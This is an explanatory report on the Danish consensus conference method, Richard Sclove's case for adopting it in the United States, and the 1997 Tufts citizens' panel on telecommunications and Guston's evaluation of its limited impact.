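# Richard Sclove and the Danish-Style Consensus Conference in the United States

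## How a Danish consensus conference works

In a consensus conference, a small panel of lay people studies a disputed technical issue, questions experts about it in public and writes a joint advisory report. The Danish Board of Technology, an advisory body that the Danish parliament set up in 1986, held the first one in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Richard Sclove, who earned a master's degree in nuclear engineering and a doctorate in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the procedure's early champion in the United States. He founded the Loka Institute, a non-profit organisation in Amherst, Massachusetts, that works to make science and technology responsive to democratically chosen priorities. He published *Democracy and Technology* in 1995 and initiated the first American trial of the Danish procedure in 1997.

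The consensus conference is a form of technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society to help people who must make decisions about it. The US Congress created the first lasting institution for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. According to Sclove's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), OTA produced 20 to 30 assessments a year on an annual budget of about $31 million, and a typical report took two years. Its staff took advice from outside specialists and interest groups. They occasionally tried to involve a wider public but never did so regularly, according to Guston's *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (1998). Congress closed OTA in 1995. By then several European countries had set up their own offices based on the American example, and the Danish office had taken up participatory technology assessment,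 in which lay people, as well as experts and interest groups, form and state judgments.

### American origins

The Danes had borrowed the format from American medicine. In 1977 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, began holding "consensus development conferences", at first to settle a controversy over breast cancer screening. The panels consisted of experts. Denmark's Medical Research Council copied the idea in 1983, again with breast cancer as the first topic.

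Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark* describes the medical version. Specialists spent the first day presenting about fifteen papers. On the second day, a panel of doctors, academics, journalists, politicians and patients' representatives questioned them, then worked into the night writing a statement. The panel presented the statement on the third morning, and the specialists could correct only factual mistakes. Under this rule, the 1983 panel declined to recommend general mammography screening because it found no evidence of clinical benefit, although the experts in the room held the opposite view.

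The basic procedure was already in use with medical panels when the Board of Technology gave the questioning to lay people in 1987. Because lay people need time to learn a subject, the Board added two weekends of preparation. It also let them write the main questions, which a planning committee had written for the medical panels.

### The procedure

The Danish Board of Technology first chooses a topic. According to its 2002 description, *Consensus Conference*, a suitable topic has current social relevance, needs expert input, has clear limits and touches on attitudes that people have not yet settled. Sclove adds that parliament should be about to deal with it, and that it should be broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. The toxicity of one chemical would leave fifteen beginners little to judge except laboratory data, and they could hardly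 master a national strategy in two weekends.

Next the Board appoints a steering committee of people with differing views. A typical committee has an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, a member of a public interest group and a project manager from the Board's own staff. The committee oversees the organisers and screens the background paper that the lay panel will read. If the industry researcher and the public interest group member have both approved the paper, neither side can easily complain later that it was slanted.

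The Board recruits the lay panel by advertising in newspapers or writing to a random sample of about 2,000 people. Candidates send in a one-page letter about their background and their reasons for wanting to take part. About 100 to 200 people apply, and the Board picks about fifteen, aiming for a mix of age, sex, education, occupation and region. It leaves out anyone with much prior knowledge of the topic or a particular interest in it, because it wants people who will come to the evidence fresh. Panels have included factory workers, homemakers and garbage collectors as well as university graduates. But panelists are still volunteers, and at least nine in ten of the people invited never reply. Sclove concedes that a panel is not a scientific sample of the Danish population, and Guston cites another scholar, Fixdal, who called this the method's Achilles' heel.

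The lay panel first meets for a weekend with a facilitator who knows how to run a fair discussion but doesn't know the subject, which makes it hard to steer the conclusions. The members discuss a background paper on the politics surrounding the topic and begin to draft the questions they want answered. The Board then assembles an expert panel to suit those questions. It includes scientists who disagree with one another, specialists in ethics or social science, and representatives of trade unions, industry and environmental groups. At a second weekend, the lay panel reads more, refines its questions and can ask the Board to add or drop experts. The experts prepare short answers in everyday language. Because the questions came first, the experts have to address what the lay panel wants to know, even if they would have chosen other topics.

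The public forum follows. It has lasted three days at some conferences and four at others, with the extra day used for writing. Sclove described three days in *Citizen-Based Technology Assessment?* (1994) and four in 2010. The 1989 conference on mapping the human genome took three days, according to the lay panel's printed conclusions, TeknologiNaevnet's *Consensus Conference on the Application of Knowledge* (1989). (Teknologinævnet was the Board's Danish name at the time.) The gene therapy conference of September 1995 took four, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*. The Board still gave three days as the standard in 2002, so the change was perhaps never formal.

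On the first day, each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions from the lay panel and, if time allows, from the audience. At a conference on genetically modified food in March 1999, the panel had prepared ten main questions, and each expert took one or two. Phil Bereano, an American critic of biotechnology who attended, described the event in the Loka Institute's *Citizens Panel on Gene-Modified Food* (1999) and estimated the audience at about 150. On the second day, the lay panel cross-examines the experts in public to fill gaps and press them on points where they contradict one another. Sclove reports that observers usually find this the most dramatic part. The organisers of the 1997 trial near Boston had to leave it out. The experts then leave, and the lay panel spends the rest of that day and all of the third writing its report, the consensus statement. The Board provides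 secretaries and editors but has no say over the content.

On the fourth day the experts hear the statement and may correct outright factual errors, but they may not dispute the panel's judgments. In 1999 some experts also suggested how the panel could make its points more strongly. The lay panel then presents its work at a national press conference. Sclove says this usually takes place in the parliament building, though the gene therapy panel met in a Copenhagen theatre and the food panel in a converted warehouse. A member of parliament may reply on the spot, as the chairman of the food committee did in 1999, when he backed the panel's call for labelling. Afterwards the Board spreads the conclusions through leaflets, videos and local debates. The whole process takes about six months.

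A consensus conference does not require full agreement. Sclove explains that the Board chose the word "consensus" because even a divided legislature has to settle on one policy, and the Board wanted to know whether a mixed group of lay people could agree on what that policy should be. Danish panels often agree on most points, but they also record their disagreements. In 1989, 14 of the 15 members of the genome panel wanted a law against most screening of fetuses for conditions such as colour-blindness, and one did not. A Dutch panel on animal biotechnology issued separate majority and minority opinions in 1993, and its organisers called the event a "public debate" rather than a consensus conference. Sclove values the informed judgment of ordinary citizens, even if the report amounts to a "reasoned dissensus".

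### Genetically engineered animals, 1992

Sclove introduced Americans to the method using the example of a conference held on 23–25 September 1992 (Skovgaard 1992, an expert paper in *Consensus conference on technological animals 23-25 September 1992*). A lay panel had to say what scientists and breeders should be free to do with animals' genes.

The members neither endorsed nor rejected the technology as a whole. They judged it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets, but ethical to use the same methods to develop a treatment for human cancer. They thought the ecological risk depended on whether an animal could escape. Engineered animals in the wild might crowd out other species or pass unwanted traits to them, but the panel saw no appreciable hazard in engineered cows in a fenced field. It approved of freezing sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity. It was more troubled by patents,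 because members feared that a patent on an animal would encourage people to treat animals purely as objects, and that humans might be next.

The panel's influence is harder to establish. Sclove wrote in 1994 that its conclusions influenced later legislation, but he did not name a law. Parliament did exclude genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme, but Sclove credits that to conferences in the late 1980s, before this panel met. In May 1997, Parliament also called for limits on animal cloning. *Notat om kloning af dyr* (2002), a memo by the Danish science ministry, traces that motion to the debate over Dolly, the cloned sheep. The evidence for an effect on industry is stronger. Sclove reports that in the early 1990s the biotechnology company Novo Nordisk reconsidered its research strategy after a lay panel deplored the design of animals to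 withstand factory farming and endorsed genetic engineering against incurable disease. He does not say which panel, but those conclusions match this panel's.

### Evidence of influence

The usual examples of influence on Danish law come from the conferences of the late 1980s. According to Sclove, parliament afterwards limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance and prohibited the irradiation of food except for dry spices. The Danish Board of Technology also describes the rules on gene testing as a result of its work. Jorgensen says that a conference on water pollution, which the prime minister had requested, had an immediate impact on parliament's decision.

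The Board ran these conferences and Sclove wanted to bring them to the United States, so neither is a disinterested source on whether they influenced legislation. The Board also picks topics that parliament is about to take up, so a new law would be likely soon after a conference even if no politician had read the report. Crediting the panel would require evidence that members of parliament voted for a provision they would otherwise have left out. Neither Sclove nor the Board provides this evidence for screening or irradiation, though the sequence of events is consistent with the panels having had an influence.

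Simon Joss's *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998) reported a postal survey of members of parliament, in-depth interviews and a public opinion poll. By Sclove's account, the members were generally appreciative, and several eagerly pulled conference reports down from their office shelves. This is good evidence that the reports reached them, but weaker evidence that the reports changed any votes. Joss concluded that lay participation helps elected institutions assess technology but does not do it for them. He also concluded that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate, which matters to anyone who hopes to use the method in another country.

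Surveys in 1995 found that about 35 percent of Danes were familiar with the process, which is remarkable given that the Board had by then held fourteen conferences with roughly two hundred panelists in total. A European Commission study in 1991 found that Danes were more likely to understand and support their country's biotechnology policies than citizens of other European countries were. But the Board had also subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology, and a comparison between countries cannot separate the effect of the panels from the effect of those debates or of other differences between Denmark and the rest of Europe.

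### The Board after 2010

Parliament had viewed the Board favourably, but on 15 November 2011 the government and all the other parties in parliament agreed to enlarge a reserve for research, partly by ending the Board's annual grant, which was 10.5 million kroner that year. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill to abolish the Board, sets out the terms. Three days after the deal, the Board's counterparts abroad protested in an open letter through EPTA (2011), the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies. Parliament still repealed the Act of 1995 in 2012. That Act had directed the Board to favour methods that involve individual members of the public directly in its assessments.

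The organisation survived as a private non-profit foundation, funded by commercial income according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, it merged with another Danish participation group, DeltagerDanmark, in 2023 and has been called Democracy X since 2024. It still works with members of the Danish parliament, and by the time of the merger it was organising citizen panels for the European Commission.

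The Board had largely stopped holding consensus conferences before its grant ended. The last two on Sclove's list, on brain research and new genetically modified crops, date from 2005. Lars Klüver, who managed the first lay conference and later became the Board's director, is wary of recommending any single method, according to newDemocracy's *Consensus Conferences with Lars Kluver*.

A recent descendant of the consensus conference took up animals again. In 2024 a broad majority in parliament decided to consult citizens on animal welfare, and Democracy X and a partner organisation ran the resulting citizens' assembly between January and April 2026. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Fewer pigs, more space*, the organisers invited 10,012 randomly selected adults and, from the 491 who showed interest, drew 36 by lot to match the population in age, gender and region. The members heard scientists,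 pig farmers and animal welfare groups over about 32 hours, then wrote 33 proposals, including fewer pigs, more space for each pig and an end to live pig exports. They presented these on 2 September 2026 to the responsible minister and a parliamentary committee. The minister promised to take the proposals seriously. The committee's chairman found some of them "pretty radical and categorical" and said they lacked an estimate of the economic consequences. The members are due to hear within six months what has happened to their proposals, none of which parliament is obliged to adopt.

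## Sclove's case for bringing the method to the United States

Sclove's interest in who decides about technology began with nuclear power. In May 1996 he told Democracy Now! that everywhere he tried to go to college, someone tried to build a nuclear plant next door. Local people were never keen, and he wondered why anyone could impose a plant on them without giving them a say.

In *Democratizing Technology*, a January 1994 opinion piece for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Sclove (1994) complained that three groups dominated technology policy: the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories, elite academic scientists, and business. He briefly described the Danish consensus conference panels as one remedy, but gave most of the space to others, such as social-impact statements modelled on environmental ones and university centres that would do research for local communities.

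By the end of that year, Sclove had made the panels a separate proposal. For his memo *Citizen-Based Technology Assessment?*, he interviewed Klüver, two people at Dutch institutes and Norman Vig, an American political scientist who had already recommended the method at a briefing at OTA. He described the procedure and answered two objections, that Denmark is unusually homogeneous and that fifteen people are too few. The organisers he spoke to were "tremendously enthusiastic" about the quality of the panels' judgment, though they were assessing their own events. The Context Institute published a shorter version of the memo in 1995.

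"Town Meetings on Technology" followed in *Technology Review* in 1996 and became a book chapter in 2000. In the chapter, Sclove compared a Danish lay report with an OTA study of the same subject. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), he added a full critique of OTA, an account of why experts and interest groups overlook things, cost estimates and replies to members of Congress. According to *Richard Sclove*, a biography from CSPO, a policy centre at Arizona State University, he wrote it to support the launch of a national assessment network. The 2010 work is advocacy, but its endnotes contain a good deal of evidence against his case.

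### The right to a say

Sclove argues that everyone pays for technology through taxes and purchases, and lives with the results. In the 1994 newspaper essay *For Architects of the Info-Highway, Some Lessons From the Concrete Interstate*, Sclove and Jeffrey Scheuer extended this argument to people who would never use a computer, because the new networks would change their lives too.

Sclove also thinks that technical decisions can change how a country governs itself. In the late nineteenth century, sewage in drinking water spread typhoid in American cities. State governments responded by creating regional authorities to run water and sewage systems. Public health improved dramatically, but power moved away from city governments, where workers and other residents could more easily make themselves heard. Sclove says that other technical and institutional solutions would have protected both health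 and local democracy, and that nobody debated the shift in power as a political issue.

Sclove concludes from this that citizens deserve "direct participation or effective representation" in decisions about technology. Since effective representation would be enough, and Americans already elect representatives, he needs to show that Congress represents them badly on this subject. He argues that at most a handful of members have time to study an emerging technology, and that none can know what voters will think of something that doesn't exist yet. Opinion polls mostly record the views of people who have not studied the question, while lobbyists are well informed but speak for their own groups. A lay panel gives some idea of what the public would think if it had time to learn.

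That is a reasonable case for better-informed representation. It doesn't establish a right to a consensus conference, because everyone has the right and only about fifteen people get a seat. The panel is a second, unelected set of representatives for everyone else.

### What experts and interest groups miss

Sclove doubts that experts can supply what Congress lacks, because even those who disagree with one another have a lot in common. They tend to want more research money and less government interference in their own field. They are highly educated and affluent, and until recently were disproportionately white and male. Their influence depends on technical knowledge, so they stand to lose some influence when a debate turns to ethics. He thinks this leads them, usually without noticing, to reduce a dispute over something like hazardous waste to the measurable probability of harm.

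His main evidence is the comparison with OTA. In its 1988 study of human genome research, OTA gave ethics 11 of 218 pages, and nothing of substance from that chapter reached the summary, generally the only part that members of Congress or their staff read. The Danish lay panel of 1989 raised social concerns on almost every page of its report. It recalled the eugenics programmes of the 1930s and asked for more research on how environment and inheritance interact. Sclove adds that he picked a study from one of the divisions that OTA staff considered best at ethical questions.

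The two groups had different jobs, however. OTA named the division of research money as its core issue, whereas the Danish conference considered how to apply the new knowledge, so their reports would have differed even if their authors had shared an outlook. Sclove admits that his reading is partly subjective and that OTA's study had much more technical depth. His endnotes also mention OTA studies that fit his account poorly, including one from 1985 on office automation that covered the quality of working life and the effects on women and minorities.

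OTA also consulted interest groups, but Sclove argued that they would miss some of technology's social effects. In his best-known example, from 1994, he blamed cars, air conditioning, central heating and television for the decline of outdoor gatherings among neighbours. In 2010 he added window screens and streets without sidewalks, and imagined an OTA-style committee assessing such inventions before they spread. The consumer advocate would ask about price and safety, the trade unionist about wages, the environmentalist about air pollution and the realtor about zoning. Probably nobody would ask whether neighbours would stop talking to each other, because no organisation exists to defend contact between neighbours. He cites a 2008 National Research Council study, which found that widespread and important interests can lack an organised group that advocates them strongly.

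The example shows a gap in what interest groups cover, but it doesn't show that a consensus conference would fill it. Sclove imagined the committee and never put the same question to a lay panel. The harm also came from several inventions acting together, while a consensus conference usually takes one bounded topic. A lay panel on air conditioning in 1950 might well have discussed electricity bills and missed the combined effects. Sclove concedes that most participatory methods will deal with such effects only if the organisers build that aim in from the start. He makes an exception for the scenario workshop, a Danish format in which participants criticise competing visions of the future.

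Sclove is more confident that lay people will say openly what they value, because they don't risk looking unprofessional, as experts do, when they make a moral judgment in an official report. He thinks the role of lay panelist encourages people to speak as citizens, and that even an astrophysicist on a lay panel about genetics would do so. He does not claim that ordinary people are naturally more public-spirited. If the panel is diverse enough, some of its members' personal quirks should cancel out, leaving an approximation of the common good as that group sees it.

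Sclove also says lay people know things that experts don't, but his evidence for this fits the consensus conference less well. In the 1970s a Canadian inquiry led by the judge Thomas Berger travelled 17,000 miles to hear nearly 1,000 Inuit and Indian residents talk about a proposed gas pipeline. Inuit hunters helped the inquiry understand the biology of the Beaufort Sea, and the government rejected the original route. The hunters were useful because they knew the area and had a stake in it. The Danish selection rules would probably have kept them off the lay panel, although the organisers could have called them as witnesses.

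### The criticism of OTA

Sclove considered OTA's reports rigorous and good value, and thought the country worse off without them. But he objected to the staff's claim to be neutral, arguing that they took for granted values such as efficiency and economic growth while leaving out others that people could just as reasonably hold. John Gibbons, the agency's third director, explained that the staff sometimes gave Congress an even number of policy options to avoid seeming to favour the middle one. The staff also tended to study one class of technology at a time. Of 41 studies and reports from 1994, Sclove found only one that dealt reasonably fully with several classes together.

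Daryl Chubin, a former OTA staff member who read a draft, called the charge that OTA had no citizen participation "outrageous". He was thinking of the interest groups that advised on each report, but Sclove is right that these are different from lay citizens. OTA rarely consulted lay citizens, though for a 1991 study of adolescent health it set up an advisory panel of 21 young people aged 10 to 19.

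Sclove's criticism of OTA's speed is less fair. He compared the six months needed for a Danish conference with OTA's two years, and in 2010 gave a range of 2 to 12 months for participatory methods in general. His figure for OTA is about right, since an internal review of 18 studies found an average of 26 months, although the agency's records were imprecise. But lay panels are quick partly because they rely on research that experts have already done, and that a lay panel would not produce in six months. The Dutch panel on animal biotechnology in 1993, for example, used an OTA study as its starting point.

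Sclove also argues that OTA closed partly because it had never involved citizens or done much public outreach, and so had no broad constituency to defend it in 1995. The Danish Board of Technology does not fit this theory well, since it had done both for years and still lost its grant. An attempt to restore OTA's funding failed in 2009, when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress. A lack of public support could explain this failure, but so could the reason opponents usually gave, that other agencies could do the work.

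### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that Denmark is small and fairly homogeneous, so its citizens find it easier to agree. Sclove accepts this, but agreement was never his main aim, and he points out that American juries routinely reach agreement in complex and bitter cases. The jury comparison only partly answers the objection, because a jury chooses between a few verdicts, while a lay panel has to write its own recommendations. By 2010 organisers had used the method in at least 16 countries besides Denmark, including Japan, South Korea and Argentina. This is better evidence that the method can be used elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a foreign legislature will pay attention as the Danish one did.

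Sclove also accepts that fifteen people are a "feeble statistical sample" of the United States. If one American in ten holds a certain view, even a random panel of fifteen has about a one in five chance of including nobody who holds it (0.9 to the power of 15 is 0.21). With 24 members, the number Sclove assumed in 2010 for an American conference, the chance falls to about 8 percent. He suggested holding several panels or one larger one for important issues, but he didn't want to lose the benefits of a small group. According to a review of *Democracy and Technology* in a collection at Elon University, he warned that electronic town meetings and deliberative polls, which survey a large sample after discussion, "sacrifice intimacy" and make manipulation by elites more likely.

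Sclove's main reply is that the panels only advise, and that hearing from fifteen citizens is better than hearing from none. That is a good answer if the panels are meant to start a public debate. But in 2010 he also presented them as a way for Congress to learn "the informed will of the American people", which fifteen people can't reliably represent.

The selection of participants raises a further difficulty. In answering worried members of Congress, Sclove writes that participants "do not self-select" and that organisers choose them at random to match the population. Elsewhere in the same report he calls them volunteers, each motivated enough to answer an invitation or an advertisement. The two descriptions are consistent only if he means the Danish procedure, in which organisers choose among volunteers. This procedure stops an interest group from packing the meeting, which was Sclove's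 concern after partisan media helped fill congressional town halls with angry opponents of health reform in August 2009. But organisers can match the population for age, sex and income and still end up with fifteen people who are unusually interested in public affairs.

Sclove also answered the charge that Americans are too apathetic or too ignorant to take part. After the 1997 trial, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute, he contrasted the panelists' behaviour with the claim that only government and business officials are competent and caring enough to be involved. By 2010 he could cite 16 American events as proof that people were willing and able to participate. That is enough for an organiser who needs two dozen people, but it is weak evidence about the public as a whole, since apathetic people don't answer the invitation. His earlier proposal to pay panelists would at least help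 those who are interested but short of time or money.

Some members of Congress worried that panels would usurp their authority. Vern Ehlers, a Republican and a physicist, raised this concern in 2009, and Robert Walker, then chairman of the House Science Committee, had taken a similar view in 1995. Sclove found this worry hard to take seriously from people who meet lobbyists every day, and pointed out that the panels have no binding power. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) likewise describes consensus conferences as intended to complement existing democratic decision-making. Sclove's reply is legally sound, but he also wanted public bodies that commission a panel to delay their decision until it reports and then to respond formally, as some British local authorities have agreed to do by contract. This would put some pressure on legislators, who could otherwise ignore the panel.

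He has a better answer to the complaint that panels duplicate congressional hearings. Witnesses at hearings are mostly experts or representatives of organised groups. A consensus conference hears from the same kinds of people, but citizens who belong to neither category weigh the testimony.

The last objection is cost. After the 1997 trial, Sclove estimated that a citizens' panel would cost $300,000 to $500,000, which he called trivial compared with the sums at stake in major technology decisions. In 2010 he estimated $400,000 to $800,000 for an American conference with 24 participants and $150,000 to $300,000 for a European one with about 15. Travel, lodging and publicity account for much of the difference. By comparison, an OTA study had cost $700,000 to $1.4 million in 2009 dollars.

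A panel is therefore cheaper than an OTA study, but Sclove wanted the country to have both, so the panel would be an extra expense. His firmest figures for savings, including one of more than $500 million, come from OTA's expert studies. For panels, he relied on examples from industry. Monsanto had invested $300 million in synthetic hormones to raise cows' milk production before facing years of controversy, and he argued that citizens could have warned it about the opposition. A representative of Danish industry said that public participation had helped companies foresee some negative reactions and improve their products early. Sclove also took the spread of participatory methods in Europe as a sign that other countries found them worth the money. However, he reported in an endnote that the Danish Board of Technology had stopped holding consensus conferences because it found them too expensive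 on its reduced budget.

In 1994 Sclove wrote that the question was probably when and where Americans would try the method. A trial could check several of his claims. It would show whether ordinary Americans would give up several days to study a technical subject, and whether people of different races, incomes and education could agree on recommendations. Anyone could then compare the panel's report with what experts and interest groups had already said, to see whether it added anything. It would take longer to learn whether decision-makers had taken notice, and the best evidence would be an official who changed a decision because of the report.

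## The 1997 citizens' panel on telecommunications

The first American trial of the Danish procedure took place at Tufts University, just outside Boston, on 2–4 April 1997. The organisers called it the Citizens' Panel on Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy. According to Sclove's 2010 report for the Wilson Center, they left out the word "consensus" to avoid confusion.

The Loka Institute organised the panel with several other bodies, including the Massachusetts Foundation for the Humanities, *Technology Review* magazine, two parts of the University of Massachusetts and a Tufts programme called EPIIC (Education for Public Inquiry and International Citizenship). *Getting Students to Think Globally* (Rubin, 1997) explains that EPIIC students take a year-long course, on a new international topic each year, and organise a symposium. The 1997 topic was the future of democracy, and the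 panel met in connection with that year's symposium.

The National Science Foundation (1997) contributed $15,000, nearly a quarter of the budget. Its grant record describes the project as "exploratory and high risk", partly because of the familiar objection that Denmark is small and homogeneous. The project's procedural aims were to show that Americans could deliberate as successfully as Europeans and that others could easily repeat the process and make it part of policy-making.

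### Recruitment and cost

The organisers bought a list of 2,000 random telephone numbers in the Boston area. In January 1997 EPIIC students called about 1,000 of them and found 125 potential panelists. They sent each one an overview of the project, a questionnaire and Sclove's "Town Meetings on Technology", which argues for consensus conferences.

The telephone calls did not produce a varied enough group, so staff also put up posters and contacted community organisations. They chose nine panelists from the calls and six from this outreach. The panel had eight women and seven men, with five people aged 34 or under, five aged 35 to 49 and five aged 50 or older. They included a retired corrections officer, an arts administrator, an engineer and someone who restored cars. According to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Ordinary Folks Recommend Good Policy*, one panelist lived in a homeless shelter.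 Nine of the fifteen had finished college. Sclove reported that six had never used the Internet and that three of those had never used a computer.

Four panelists (27 percent) were African-American, compared with 6.4 percent of the county's population. Strict proportion would have given the panel only one African-American member, which was a good reason to depart from it. The staff and steering committee admitted to Guston that their selection had probably favoured civic-minded people. That bias is harder to correct because census data don't measure civic-mindedness.

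Each panelist received $100 a day for seven days, plus food and transport. Some said the payment was important to their taking part and the transport was crucial, which supports Sclove's earlier argument for paying participants. The daily payments came to $10,500, about a sixth of the budget, which Guston puts at about $64,000, or roughly $4,270 per panelist. Sclove's figure of $60,000 works out to $4,000 per panelist.

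That was cheap compared with Sclove's 2010 estimate for a national conference of $17,000 to $33,000 per participant, not adjusted for inflation. The Tufts panelists all lived nearby, and the experts received only travel expenses. Health Canada's guide to public involvement also presents citizens' panels as a cheaper alternative to deliberative polls. It mentions a 1996 poll that brought together more than 600 Americans and produced a more scientifically rigorous result, but cost several million dollars. If the total was $3 million, however, the poll cost about $5,000 per person, not much more than the Tufts panel, so the panel was cheaper mostly because it involved fewer people.

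### Preparation and testimony

The lay panel spent two weekends in late February and early March with professional facilitators. Members got to know one another, learned to use the Internet and discussed a background paper by Herb Brody, an editor at *Technology Review*. They divided the subject into four parts: Internet access, lifelong education, rules on content and standards, and the governance of the new technologies. Staff contacted about 100 experts to find sixteen who could answer the panel's questions. Seven came from business, four from universities, three from government and two from non-profit organisations.

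Six of the steering committee's twelve members, including Sclove, also testified as experts, so they had to judge the balance of an expert panel they belonged to. The committee held its first meeting in January and another in March, whereas the committee for a British consensus conference had held seven. Sclove later wrote that the project director had too little time and staff to consult the committee properly.

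The most serious lapse concerned computers in schools. Sclove thought a lay panel should hear at least three very different expert opinions on every contested issue, but on this one, this panel heard three similar, upbeat presentations from supporters of computers in education and none from a critic.

Critics were available. In their 14 May newsletter, Talbott and Monke (1997) published a letter by Lowell Monke about a plan by schools in Des Moines, Iowa, to buy thousands of computers with state money. A consulting firm had told the school district that supporting the machines for five years would cost nearly five times as much as buying them. Monke thought this estimate was high, but pointed out that the district had not budgeted for any extra technical support. A witness with this experience could have prompted the panel to ask who would pay to keep the computers working.

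The panel heard ten hours of testimony on 2 and 3 April. The organisers could not afford to pay the experts to stay for a second day, so the panel did not cross-examine them jointly. Sclove thought the process had worked reasonably well without this step, but regretted that panelists could not play the experts off against one another. Cross-examination would probably have helped little on computers in schools, because the witnesses agreed on that subject.

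### What the panel recommended

The lay panel deliberated late into the night and presented a four-page consensus statement at a press conference on 4 April. The panel asked for protection of personal privacy on the Internet, mandatory community involvement in telecommunications policy, and the return of a percentage of high-tech companies' earnings to communities and non-profit organisations. A member of the steering committee disapprovingly told Guston's interviewers that the panel had also joined "the rush to hardwire every school".

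Anthony Flint of the *Boston Globe* thought the recommendations leaned noticeably to the left. One member of the steering committee took their public-interest slant as proof that the panel was independent, since business had supplied more witnesses than any other group. This is reasonable evidence of independence from industry, but not from the organisers, mostly universities and non-profit groups, who had chosen the witnesses and the reading. Another participant said the panelists "didn't come up with anything new".

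### Guston's search for an impact

The organisers had intended to evaluate the panel but could not raise enough money. Guston, a political scientist at Rutgers University who attended all the public sessions, volunteered his graduate class. In autumn 1997, seven to nine months after the event, his students interviewed 37 people by telephone. They reached 14 of the 15 panelists and all but two of the experts.

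Guston looked for four kinds of impact. An actual impact was a change in a public decision, such as a law, regulation or budget. An impact on general thinking was a change in how policy-makers and other influential people outside the panel discussed telecommunications or citizen participation. The other two kinds were learning by the experts and organisers, and learning by the panelists and the wider public. He added these because a panel might teach people something useful without changing any policy.

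Nobody, including the people from government who had taken part, identified any actual impact. The organisers replied that influencing policy had not been a main goal and that they had wanted to test whether the method would work. The project manager said the panelists had been briefed on upcoming legislation but chose not to address it. Yet several panelists said the prospect of attention from Vice President Al Gore had motivated them. Guston warned that, because organisers had now shown the method could work, holding more panels without planning for an impact would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

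He attributed the lack of impact partly to the topic, "Telecommunications and the future of democracy", which was so broad that the panel's statement was too general for officials to use. The organisers had chosen telecommunications because they thought the media were most interested in it, and because federal regulators were working out how to provide universal Internet access. But the regulators' remaining decisions were much more detailed than anything in the panel's statement.

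The timing was also poor. Government respondents said that Congress had already dealt with the subject in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Guston's 1998 paper mistakenly dates the Act to three months before the panel. The court decision published by the ACLU (1996) gives the signing date as 8 February 1996, which was almost fourteen months before the panel met. The correct date strengthens the respondents' complaint, because Congress had had more than a year to move on to other things.

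The panel also had weak ties to people in power. No public agency had asked for its advice. Its main link to Congress was Edward Markey, the Democrat who represented the district and had chaired the House telecommunications subcommittee until his party lost its majority. Markey said he hoped the process would "be repeated in other parts of the country and on other issues". But two members of his staff told the interviewers that the report was not timely for Congress. Markey could praise the process without acting on any of the panel's recommendations, so his staff's answers are better evidence of how useful the panel was to him.

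The organisers tried to reach more senior people. They appealed to Gore but lost access when his staff changed. The head of the federal agency that advised the president on telecommunications could not attend, and neither could Connie Morella, the Republican who chaired the House technology subcommittee. An aide to Morella received the report but gave it little attention.

One steering committee member blamed politicians, who "don't really care what people think". Guston objected that organisers who assume this may never produce anything politicians can use. Guston's explanation fits the panel's decision not to address pending legislation, but the failed invitations suggest that the organisers would have struggled to get a hearing even with a more practical report.

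There was little evidence that the panel affected general thinking. None of the three congressional staff members interviewed had learned anything about telecommunications from the panel, and none had passed its report beyond their own office. The method attracted more interest. One steering committee member briefed three government agencies, and the White House Council on Environmental Quality asked about planning a regional or national panel on an environmental issue. Two foundations considered panels on other subjects, but neither found the funding.

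### What the participants learned

Of the 20 experts, organisers and steering committee members interviewed, only three had learned something about telecommunications, but 11 had learned something about citizen participation, typically that ordinary people could make reasoned judgments. Many had come hoping to find this, and Guston was unsure how much they had learned beyond what they were already inclined to believe.

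One steering committee member disapproved of the lay panel's recommendation to wire every school. He had listened to the experts and concluded that there was no evidence that computers improved learning. Guston suggested that the panelists might have missed this point, valued something other than test results, or heard too narrow a range of witnesses. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, because the committee member was not present when the panelists discussed the issue.

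The students asked the 14 panelists about their knowledge, their attitudes and what they had done since April.

| What the panelists told Guston's interviewers | Number out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Had followed telecommunications issues since the panel | 14 |
| Would be very likely to take part in another panel | 14 |
| Had a different or better understanding of the technological issues facing the country | 12 |
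| Thought such panels could rebuild trust between citizens and government | 12 |
| Had advised family, friends or neighbours about issues from the panel | 10 |
| Had learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications | 9 |
| Had learned about the policy process and citizens' role in it | 9 |
| Were dissatisfied with the final report | 5 |
| Felt more empowered to influence public decisions | 4 |
| Had joined new groups because of the panel | 2 |

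The panelists valued the experience. Four went online afterwards and two enrolled in computer classes, though many other Americans were also going online in 1997, so the panel may not have been the only reason. The panel had less effect on their sense of political power. A steering committee member had "no doubt" that the panelists felt more empowered, but only four of them said they did. Some thought panels could rebuild trust only if the government listened, and by the time of the interviews they had seen little sign that it had.

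Those who disliked the report had practical complaints. One said it offered "no real solutions", and another said they had needed more time to write and were "rushing in the end". The Danish Board sometimes added a fourth day to allow more time for writing. At Tufts, the panel heard its last witnesses on 3 April and met the press the next morning.

### Press coverage and a Canadian imitation

The panel opened just after one of the worst spring snowstorms in Boston's history. The storm kept a *New York Times* reporter away, filled the regional headlines for days and probably reduced the audience at the public sessions.

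A Boston television station covered the press conference on its evening and late news, and Flint's column ran in the *Globe* the next day. The column brought a couple of telephone calls and no known letters to the editor. Guston found three other items in print, in *Technology Review*, *Yes!* magazine and the newsletter of the Massachusetts humanities foundation, but participants in the project had written or published all of them. Sandra Hackman, a member of the steering committee, wrote the *Technology Review* editorial, which praised the panelists' "poise and sophistication".

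A British consensus conference had generated 128 press reports and 25 radio broadcasts, but its organisers had a full-time media officer and eighteen months to prepare, so the snow explains only part of the difference. Guston also blamed the broad topic and the lack of prominent sponsors.

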